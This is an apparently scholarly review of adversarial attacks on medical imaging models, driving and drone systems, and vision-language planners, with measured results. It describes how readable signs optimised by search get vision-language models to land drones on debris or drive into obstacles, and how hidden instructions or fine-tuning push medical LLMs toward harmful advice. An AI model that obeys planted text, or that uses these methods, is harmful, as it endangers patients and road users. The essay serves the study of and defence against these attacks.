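Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital takes grey scans of 10,000 pixels, which vary in two ways. Exposure makes every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, and grain changes each pixel independently. Each has a standard deviation of 0.02 per pixel. The model behaves linearly near two scans, A and B. Its answer for A flips if someone adds a particular fine pattern that lightens half the pixels by 0.005 and darkens the other half by the same amount. Its answer for B flips if the whole scan becomes lighter by 0.02.

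| Scan | Change that flips the answer | $\ell_\infty$ margin | Chance that natural variation flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A precise pattern of light and dark pixels | 0.005 | Practically zero |
| B | A slightly lighter exposure | 0.02 | 16% |

Exposure cannot flip A, because its effects on the two halves of the pattern cancel out. Grain could flip A only if it lined up with the pattern and its effect were 25 times the usual size. An exposure one standard deviation above average is enough to flip B.

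A per-input check with a budget of 0.01 would flag A and pass B. A hospital worried about accidents needs the reverse. The check does suit a hospital worried about attackers, who could flip the prediction for A by changing each pixel by just over one grey level but would need five levels for B.

Scher and Trügler estimate $R(x)$ by drawing 10,000 realistic variations of an input and counting how many change the answer. They tested this on two small standard datasets and on a network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport will fall below 10 kilometres. For the airport, they could estimate the likely errors in the inputs because the weather data include ten alternative versions of each hour's conditions. On the two standard datasets, ranking inputs by $R(x)$ gave a partly different order from ranking them by distance to the nearest adversarial example. Many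 of the airport predictions were almost certain to stay the same and none was more likely than not to change, which could not have been determined from the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Scher and Trügler seem too pessimistic in thinking that sampling suits only inputs with few dimensions. The error of a sampled percentage depends on the number of samples, not the number of pixels. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, although measuring very rare flips would take more samples. The harder problem is describing how a scan or a road scene could realistically change. If the hospital in the example underestimated how much its exposure varies, it would also underestimate the risk to scan B.

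### Signs that the model reads and obeys

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in words, and engineers have begun to use them to plan what cars and drones do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such models with signs that anyone could read. Their attacker places a sign in view of the vehicle's camera, knows the vehicle's task and standing instructions, and can send the model test images but cannot see its weights.

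The attacker has to find both the right words and the right appearance for the sign. A language model proposes a short list of phrases, and a search program tries combinations of phrase and colour on a set of images. The program keeps the combinations that work best and tries similar ones next. Because the same sign has to work on several images, the attacker does not need to know exactly what the camera will see.

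Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, two general-purpose models from 2024, on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM had to respond to road scenes, such as people on a crossing. In the third, a drone system called CloudTrack had to find a police car, and the attacker put the sign on a different car. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images the search had not used.

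| Task | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% |

In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on the clear roof until the attacker added a sign reading "Safe to land". It then chose a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs. Burbano and colleagues also tested printed paper signs on a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1% in the same two positions. One GPT-4o answer mentioned that the car might hit something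 but still recommended driving on because the sign suggested it was safe.

The signs' wording mattered more than their colours, but both had an effect. On the landing task, GPT-4o followed signs with well-chosen words 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% of the time in optimised colours. It followed signs with poorly chosen words only 6.3% of the time, even in optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so some bystanders might not understand them.

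These results come from about a hundred images, a simulator and a small robot, and the models had no special training for driving, so they do not show how often such a sign would fool a commercial car. They do, however, demonstrate an attack that a check on small pixel changes was never designed to catch. Like a sticker on a stop sign, the attacker's sign changes pixels by more than any usual budget allows, and the check would examine an image that already contains it. A word that everyone can read, such as "proceed", will probably stay readable if each pixel shifts by a few grey levels, and the model's answer may well stay the same. The check would then pass the decision, and a certificate could even prove it stable. This is a prediction, because Burbano and colleagues did not measure the margins of their attacked images.

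### What a per-input check could still cover

Supporters of the input margin can reply that the worst case is the cautious choice when nobody knows the distribution of realistic changes. For a decision that is locally robust at budget $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{flip}] \le \Pr\left[\|\delta\|_p > \epsilon\right].$$

An operator would need to know how large natural changes get, but not which directions they take. This is an advantage, but it helps only if the budget covers most natural changes. Scan B passes a check at 0.01 and still has a 16% chance of flipping, because exposure often varies by more than 0.01. Grain would require an even larger budget, since the largest change it causes among 10,000 pixels is typically about 0.08, or 20 grey levels. Ngnawé and colleagues could usefully separate robust from fragile photographs only at budgets below that, so a check at 0.08 might flag nearly everything.

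Attackers may also change their methods. *Position* (2025), which is otherwise critical of research on certified defences, predicts that adversarial examples will become more dangerous as more models enter systems that people have a reason to manipulate. If hospitals and carmakers blocked the easier attacks, small perturbations could become the easiest method left.

A check can search any set of changes that engineers can describe, such as blur, rotation or lighting, not only changes bounded by a norm. For scan B, trying every brightness change up to ten grey levels in either direction would take 20 extra forward passes and would find the flip at the sixth level. Checking every combination of 21 brightness levels, 21 rotation angles and five blur strengths would take 2,205 passes. Gilmer and colleagues support work on errors under noise, shifts and rotations, but they warn that the best defences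 against norm-bounded changes do not seem to work against other threats. An operator would have to choose and test each set of changes separately.

Readable signs are harder to describe in this way. Burbano and colleagues suggest adapting provable defences against patches, which guarantee that altering one small region of an image cannot change the model's output. But a stop sign also occupies a small region, and it should change what the car does. A driving model that no small region could influence would ignore road signs and the boards that road workers hold up to direct traffic. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle itself must judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task.

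## What small perturbations have done to medical AI

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for an attacker who would need to make an undetectable change and found none. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues) proposed a candidate that year: someone who alters a medical image to commit fraud. Finlayson and others published the argument in *Science* in 2019.

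### Who would gain from an altered scan

American doctors and hospitals bill insurers with a code for each diagnosis and treatment, and some choose codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies. Medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, by one estimate. Insurers often require a specific test as proof before they pay, and Finlayson and colleagues expected them to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation as well. A dishonest doctor would then only have to alter the scan to change the algorithm's answer. The scan would still look genuine to anyone who opened it, and the insurer would have to pay under its own rules.

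Insurers, doctors and drug companies could also gain from fooling medical models. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two hypothetical eye-disease cases from Finlayson and colleagues. In one, an insurer adds noise to mildly positive photographs so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. In the other, an ophthalmologist puts a pattern on the camera lens that makes the model classify every eye as diseased. A drug company could also bias a trial in which a model judges from scans whether patients have improved. It would have a strong motive, since a typical cancer drug may bring in as much as $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

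Gilmer and colleagues' argument that an attacker could simply swap in another patient's scan is also weaker in cases of insurance fraud. Retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search its files for a duplicate. Either check would catch a swapped scan but miss a small perturbation, which leaves the identifying details intact. If the insurer runs neither check, swapping is still easier.

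Medical images also suit attackers for technical reasons. Staff take them in standard positions and exposures, so a perturbation doesn't have to work despite changes in light and angle, the way a sticker on a road sign does. Many medical models start from one of a few networks trained on ImageNet, which makes transfer attacks easier. Hospitals are also slow to replace software, so a known weakness in a model could last for years. In 2013 most American hospitals still used a catalogue of disease codes from 1978.

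Much of this was a forecast by Finlayson and colleagues, because the fraud pays only if insurers or regulators let a model's answer decide a payment or an approval, which the researchers described as a future development.

### Attacks on scans, heart traces and a dose-setting model

To show that adversarial attacks were feasible, Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers on public images to detect melanoma, collapsed lungs and eye damage from diabetes. They report that attacks on all three were highly successful, both with and without access to the model's weights.

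The most useful numbers come from Joel, Umrao and colleagues' preprint *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021), published in a journal as *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022). They trained one network for each of three tasks: telling cancerous from non-cancerous lung nodules on CT (2,600 examples), doing the same for breast lesions on mammograms (1,696), and recognising cancer in brain lesions on MRI (4,000). They then attacked the test images with perturbation limits of 0.002 and 0.004. The table shows the share of images each network classified correctly.

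| Images | Untouched | Attacked, 0.002 | Attacked, 0.004 | Attacked, 0.002, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 26.9% | 25.6% | 67.7% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 27.7% | 23.9% | 63.4% |
| Brain MRI | 86.1% | 24.3% | 6.4% | 87.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, because cancerous and non-cancerous images were equally common. The attacks on CT and mammography may have been even more effective than they appear in the table. The accuracy left at 0.004 is close to the two networks' original error rates of 24.6% and 23.6%, as we would expect if the attack had reversed nearly every answer and so made the wrong ones right. The MRI result doesn't fit this explanation, because its remaining accuracy is well below the original error rate of 13.9%.

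These budgets are much smaller than they look. Joel and colleagues rescaled the images so that pixel values had a variance of 1, so a budget of 0.004 is four thousandths of a standard deviation. If the pixels in a scan had a standard deviation of 50 grey levels out of 255, the attacker could change each pixel by at most a fifth of a grey level. Saving the scan as an ordinary 8-bit image would round most of that away. The attacker would need a file that stores finer differences in brightness, or access to the image just before it reached the model.

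With the same rescaling, the perturbation limit had to be above 0.01 for a network to misclassify most CIFAR-10 photographs, and above 0.07 for handwritten digits. Joel and colleagues suggest that medical images may be easier to attack because they are so standardised, or because the networks are too large for the task, but their comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

Adversarial training restored much of the lost accuracy. However, the retrained MRI network did better on attacked scans than the original had on untouched ones, which contradicts Joel and colleagues' statement that the retrained networks did not regain their original accuracy.

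Joel and colleagues also ranked the test images by the size of the perturbation needed to change the network's answer, then removed the 20% that flipped most easily. Accuracy on the rest rose by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. These figures imply that the networks had been right on only about 52%, 62% and 65% of the removed images. So even on an undefended network, where a check at the usual perturbation limits would flag every image, this ranking can help a hospital choose which scans to send to a radiologist. But Joel and colleagues did not compare it with a ranking by the network's confidence, which takes almost no computing to obtain. Kalita and Singh's results on ordinary networks suggest that confidence might have worked as well.

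Standard attacks on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, leave square steps in the trace that no heart could produce. Researchers solved this by smoothing the perturbation, so that the trace looked natural and still fooled the classifier. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, later tested defences against both versions on two public collections, one of single-channel recordings and the other of 12-channel recordings. They trained groups of networks to rely on different features of the signal, partly by giving each network a different band of frequencies, and used disagreement within a group as a warning.

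This method also checks each input, but it measures uncertainty rather than how far the input is from one that would change the answer. On the single-channel recordings, combining the two ways of making the networks differ worked best for separating reliable answers from doubtful ones under strong attacks. Splitting the frequencies alone did not improve accuracy. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack on both collections, but it considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered 12-channel recordings.

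Balli, Stendardo and colleagues attacked a model that judges CT test images rather than patient scans in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (June 2026). To find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a readable scan, hospitals have people judge whether a faint object is visible in test images taken at different doses. The model imitates those judgments. The images show a plastic block containing cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide. If an attacker fooled the model, a hospital might choose the wrong dose for every patient scanned with that setting.

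A one-step attack changed the model's visibility score on up to 75% of images without visibly altering them. A slower attack that searches for the smallest change that works succeeded on 52%. After adversarial training, the slower attack succeeded on only 7%, and the model performed its normal task as well as before.

The search found flips for 7% of the scores, but the other 93% may not be robust, since a failed search doesn't prove that no flip exists. The one-step attack almost never worked on the retrained model at perturbation budgets up to 0.01, but at 0.1 it changed about 60% of the scores.

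Results from other tasks are just as mixed. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (2023), a one-step attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 98.9% to 11.0%, and a defended version still fell to 27.5%. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) reports no significant loss of performance on clean chest X-rays if the network normalises clean and attacked images separately. But a hospital has to choose one of the two normalisation settings before it knows whether a scan is clean, so it would need to know how well the setting it chooses resists attack.

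Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe a transfer attack on retinal photographs that reduced one network's accuracy by 45% but reduced the accuracy of a system that looks for individual lesions by only 0.6%. The attacker had made the altered images using another network, so the lesion system might do worse against an attack designed for it.

Large language models are easier to attack. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 1,200 patient notes. The attacker tried to make the models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often and order unnecessary tests, either by hiding instructions in the text that an outside service adds to the user's question or by fine-tuning the model to behave this way. Neither method changed the patient notes, so a per-input check on a note would find no alteration.

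All these experiments used research or general-purpose models. A product cleared by a regulator may process images differently before passing them to its model, so the success rates may not apply to it.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered what mammograms showed. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, of whom 366 had biopsy-confirmed cancer and 918 were negative. They trained a classifier on 80% of the patients, then trained two generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. One inserted cancerous-looking tissue into negative mammograms, and the other removed cancerous tissue from positive ones.

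The classifier correctly labelled 44 of 74 cancers and 319 of 364 negatives on unaltered test images. The alterations changed its answer for 42 of those 44 cancers and 209 of those 319 negatives, a total of 251 out of 363 images (69.1%).

An attack that removes the visible tumour from a mammogram works differently from a small perturbation. The patient still has cancer, but the image no longer shows it. A classifier that labels the image negative is correct about the image, and a radiologist who saw nothing else might label it negative too. The altered image may therefore lie well inside the negative class, where a check would find a large margin and pass it.

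Zhou and colleagues did not measure margins, but one of their results suggests that the altered mammograms had larger margins than the real ones. The classifier separated real positive from real negative mammograms with an AUROC of 0.82. When they scored the altered images by what they now appeared to show, the AUROC rose to 0.94. At a lower resolution the effect disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.79 for the altered images.

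*Jekyll* (2021) also uses generative models to change the content of medical images, with fraud as the motive. Pittsburgh researchers later treated added noise as a separate problem and used adversarial training to defend against it, according to AuntMinnie's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks*.

Zhou and colleagues also asked five breast-imaging radiologists to say whether images were real, fake or uncertain. The radiologists first looked at 100 images they knew were real, then at another 100 real ones without being told whether they were real. The main test had 436 images, half of them fake. The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and took a second test with 440 new images. The table shows the share of each kind of image they identified correctly.

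| Reader's experience | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The headline range of 29% to 71% does not show how much the readers differed in what they took for a fake. In the first test, the least experienced reader caught 44% of fakes but failed to recognise 39% of real images as real, a result close to guessing. Training improved two readers' performance and worsened one's. On average, it raised the share of fakes caught from 46% to 49% and lowered the share of real images recognised from 83% to 78%.

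Even the best reader would struggle in a hospital, where fakes would be rare. If one mammogram in 1,000 were fake, she would have a 71% chance of catching it and would also reject about 60 real ones. But readers in the test lacked information they normally have, such as the patient's earlier mammograms and clinical notes. They also weren't asked for a diagnosis, so the test can't show how many cancers they would have missed.

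### Whether a doctor would notice the wrong answer

A small perturbation leaves the tumour visible. Zhou and colleagues think an expert might easily catch such an attack because the model's answer contradicts the image. This is convincing for an obvious tumour and a radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the model's answer, since the radiologist can still make the diagnosis without the model's help.

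The argument that a doctor would catch the model's error is less convincing for difficult scans. Finlayson and colleagues point out that even specialist radiologists disagree about many images, and that an attacker can target those images. If a doctor is unsure about a faint shadow, a model output of "no cancer" doesn't contradict the doctor's own reading. Hospitals would also most want a model's help with these scans.

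Human review works best if doctors and models make different mistakes. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, tested whether they do by blurring mammograms from 720 examinations and comparing ten radiologists with five trained networks. For soft tissue lesions, blur made the networks worse but had no effect on the radiologists. The networks had relied on fine detail, much of it outside the areas that the radiologists found most suspicious. An attacker who disturbed only that detail would probably not change the radiologist's reading. For microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits), blur made both worse, so the experiment couldn't show whether they relied on different features.

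This protection is absent when the model works alone. In April 2018 the FDA announced that it had approved the first computer vision system to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. A hospital can also unintentionally remove the doctor's check by using a model to decide which cases a doctor sees. Wiedeman and Wang note that nobody could read all the recordings from continuous heart monitoring, and they want models to pass abnormal or doubtful ones to a person. A doctor might then correct the mistake if an attack made the model label a normal trace abnormal, but nobody would review an abnormal trace that the model had been made to confidently label normal.

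In billing fraud, the doctor may be the attacker, so the doctor's review does not protect the insurer. Checking each input is therefore most justified where a model's answer takes effect without independent review, such as in automatic screening or payment.

### What is known about real attacks

Two searches from 2023 found no small-perturbation attack on a patient's case. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski searched PubMed, Google and Google Scholar for research papers on attacks against eye-image models, and describe experiments and hypothetical frauds.

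Neither search was thorough enough to rule such attacks out. The first finds only incidents that somebody recognised and reported, and the second covers only research papers in one specialty. Neither includes insurers' fraud investigations or hospitals' security records, where evidence would be more likely to appear. Neither can cover the past three years.

An attack would also be hard to prove, because the wrong answer would look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. To prove it, a hospital would need to compare the file the model received with an untouched copy from the scanner. Even so, these searches found no documented case of a patient whom a per-input check would have saved.

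### Changes that nobody intended

The effects of accidental changes are better documented. Makino and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. In an outside evaluation, this raised its false positive rate by 40%. Changing scanners can also make a model less accurate. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe a collection of 5,478 prostate MRI studies from 13 European centres. Models trained on scans from one manufacturer, or on scans taken in one way, lost an average of 0.05 in AUROC on others. This means they misordered about one more pair in 20 when comparing a more aggressive cancer with a less aggressive one.

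Joel and colleagues treat attacks as a test for this kind of problem too, expecting a model that flips under tiny perturbations to be less reliable in other hospitals. Wiedeman and Wang add that harmful perturbations may arise naturally. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments don't establish them, since an input that an attacker can easily flip, like scan A in the previous section, may still withstand natural variation. We can't infer from the MRI network's 6.4% under attack how it would perform on another manufacturer's machine.

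A per-input check could also miss errors that arise by accident. A model that has learned to treat ink as a sign of melanoma may give a wrong answer that small perturbations don't change, and a new scanner could move scans so far into the wrong class that small perturbations don't change those answers either. A hospital can measure the loss of accuracy more directly by testing the model on scans with known diagnoses from its own machines.

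## What physical attacks have done to driving systems

An attacker can alter a medical scan by editing the file. A car's camera images stay inside the car and last a fraction of a second, so an attacker on the road usually has to change the scene in front of the camera with a sticker, a poster, a pattern on another vehicle or a light.

An adversarial change to a road sign has to keep working while the sign grows in the image, the viewing angle shifts, and weather and camera noise alter the colours. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a pattern fooled a driving model in 78% of tests at 5 metres but only 56% at 10 metres, where the camera captured less of its texture. A car at 30 mph covers the 5 metres between those distances in under 0.4 seconds.

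Attackers therefore search for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. If $p$ is the pattern, $s$ is the size of the sign in the image and $M(p,s)$ is the resulting picture, they solve

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[L(M(p,s))\right]$$

where $L$ is low when the model misses the sign. They can vary the angle and brightness in the same way. A change of a few grey levels would probably not survive printing and glare, so they usually confine the change to a small area and set no limit on its strength there.

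In the best-known example, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to hide a stop sign from an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in an image. The stickers hid the sign in about 63.5% of video frames taken within 30 feet (9 metres). The experiment tested a model, not a car, but surveys such as Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri's *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* still cite stickers on signs as evidence that attacks work in the physical world.

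### From missed frames to missed stop signs

A detector that misses a sign in most frames may still see it often enough for the car to stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), using five pairings of a published attack and a detector. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then tested the effect on driving in a simulator, with no actual vehicle. The simulator deleted the sign from the car's detections at the measured rates, while software taken partly from real driving projects handled tracking, planning and braking.

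The physical attacks hid the stop sign from the detector about 45% of the time on average, and the most effective one did so 71.2% of the time. Yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. Much of the reason is the tracker, which records an object after four successive detections and deletes it only after six successive misses under the settings of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. To make the car run the sign, an attack must keep the sign out of the tracker's record until the car is too close to stop, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. With one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

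The 71.2% figure also overstates the stickers' effect. YOLO v2, the detector in that test, never found even the untouched sign beyond 20 metres, and five of the nine distance ranges in the average are beyond that point. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the untouched one. The stickers made a substantial difference only within 10 metres, which is too late to affect a car travelling at 30 mph.

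Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to suit a moving car. A sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so as a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small in many frames and large in only a few. The number of frames at size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. The new attacks weighted sizes by this distribution, where earlier attacks had weighted them equally, and ignored distances too short for the car to stop.

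This raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Against the detector YOLO v5 at 35 mph, one attack went from causing no violations to causing one in every run, although its overall missed-detection rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. At 25 mph, the same attack's violation rate never exceeded 10%.

The original result also depended on the car. When the car braked more gently at 35 mph, the unmodified attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. A wet road would also help the attacker. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a vehicle at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. On the wet road, an attack has to work only until the car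 is 51 metres from the sign, and detectors are weakest at those longer distances because the sign looks small.

Stop signs may also be an easier case for the defender. In the same simulator, a printed T-shirt designed to hide its wearer led to collisions with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, and in 82% after a redesign.

### Four cars on a rooftop

The same research group later borrowed or rented four cars that people can buy and tested them for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The four came from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers do not say which four, to protect the manufacturers.

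The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks, which are built on one model and tried on another. They reproduced three published methods, RP₂ (the 2018 stickers), SIB and FTE, and built each on two public detectors, which gave six attacks. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only 25 mph signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations to test. The researchers drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

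| Function | RP₂ | SIB | FTE | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Transfer success in the original paper | 18.9% | 46.1% | 89.8% | |

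Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three runs. The published rates did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest published rate and failed every time, although its designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

With only three runs each, the individual results are uncertain. At 95% confidence, an attack that failed all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that succeeded all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. The test used whole vehicles but recorded only what the display showed, so it does not show whether any of the cars would have failed to brake.

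### How a car's memory of signs changes the odds

Wang and colleagues think that many attacks failed because the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the sign's former position, while a speed limit appeared just after that position. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

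A car with such a memory needs to recognise a sign only once. Suppose that the approach gives it $m$ separate moments at which it could register a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each moment with probability $f$, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, but to create a false one, it need succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^m, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1-(1-f)^m.$$

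| Detection moments | Hiding a sign, 90% success at each | Creating a sign, 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With 20 moments, an attack that nearly always hides the sign at any one moment usually fails overall, and one that rarely creates a false sign at any one moment usually succeeds. Wang and colleagues' example assumes two to five moments at normal speeds, one per second. The cars on the roof, however, took about 22 seconds to cover the 50-metre approach at 5 mph, so they had roughly 20 moments. At 30 mph they would have had fewer than four. Some hiding attacks that failed on the roof might therefore succeed on a road, if motion blur didn't disrupt them.

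Independence is a strong assumption, because successive frames show the same sticker in nearly the same light. If the outcomes at all 20 moments always agreed, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and creating 10%. Car 2's three successes in a row are hard to explain if hiding had an independent 90% chance of working at each moment, because the probability of such a run would be about 0.2%. Either the stickers worked almost perfectly at each moment or the outcomes were closely correlated.

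Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. Car 1 resisted all six attacks without such a memory, and the only car they fooled had one.

The formula is more useful for judging published attacks. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, RP₂ hid a stop sign 56.8% of the time on average, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it would succeed only 6.6% of the time against a car with memory. For SIB, the figure falls from 87.1% to 45.1%. When SIB creates a false stop sign instead, the estimate is 87.6%, or 64.2% as a transfer attack. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four commercial cars, although their analysis rates that attack as easier.

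Attacks that use light also have to work consistently. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used flickering LEDs to create stripes that appeared in a camera's image of a sign but were invisible to people looking at the sign. They note that the attack is threatening only if the wrong reading stays stable over consecutive frames. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success above 90% at almost all camera positions using infrared light on a sign, and its experiments include a camera in a moving car. Both studies tested cameras and recognition models, but not how a car would respond.

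### Models that steer from camera images

Some newer systems use one end-to-end model to turn camera images into a planned path or steering commands. They may have no separate list of signs and objects that could still contain a correct detection despite an attack.

In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four planning models tested on one recorded drive. A patch with a random texture also had a success score of 100% on one model but did not change its collision rate, so the success score alone is a poor measure of danger. The experiment did not use a vehicle.

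*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who wants to control where the car goes. The researchers tested a physical platform programmed to go straight. They displayed a sequence of patches on a phone screen, and the steering changed with each one. Without patches, the average steering angle was 1.4° in one setting and 0.3° in the other. Using a phone screen makes the attack look practical, but a platform that follows one instruction is a much simpler target than a commercial car in traffic.

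A pattern can also exploit the car's own motion. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), fixed camouflage on another vehicle looked different from each angle as the car moved. The software misplaced the vehicle by 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 metres over three frames, so the vehicle appeared to be moving into the car's path, and the software braked hard. Tracking normally protects against isolated errors, but these errors formed a plausible movement, so the tracker passed them on. The tests covered perception models, trackers and driving systems.

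Isolated errors may also be enough to impair driving. In the simulations in *AD²* (2026), disturbing only some of the frames significantly reduced the performance of end-to-end driving models. Whether a single bad frame affects driving therefore depends on how the rest of the system processes it.

### Depth and exposure

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with a pair of cameras. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts sideways between them. A larger shift means a closer object. Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The distance is then 300 metres divided by the shift in pixels, so an obstacle 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If stripes on the obstacle repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels fit the images just as well, and they would put it at 15 and 7.5 metres respectively.

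The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reports that repeated patterns misled several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger a response such as braking. They used simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site. Fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

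The announcement gives no success rates, and earlier work suggests that simple repetition doesn't always work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a depth model estimated the distance to a patch with a simple repeated pattern as 7.1 metres, when it was actually 7 metres away. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identified repetition, gaps and sharp edges as three important features, and tested patches that had them with cameras on an unmanned ground vehicle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole car with a texture that blends into the background of the depth map, and tested the effect on Apollo.

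Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, attacked the way cameras handle scenes that are partly bright and partly dark. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession, from short to long, and merge them into one high dynamic range (HDR) image. This works only if the light stays steady between exposures. A lamp that flashes 120 times a second will flash about six times during a 50-millisecond exposure, but usually not at all during a 0.8-millisecond one. The exposures then don't match, and the merged image may come out almost black.

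They first tested seven cameras in isolation. The flashing lamp made 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera extremely dark compared with steady light, while some other cameras produced brighter images. More than a quarter of frames from a camera not using HDR were also severely darkened, though few were extremely dark, so HDR merging is probably not the only cause.

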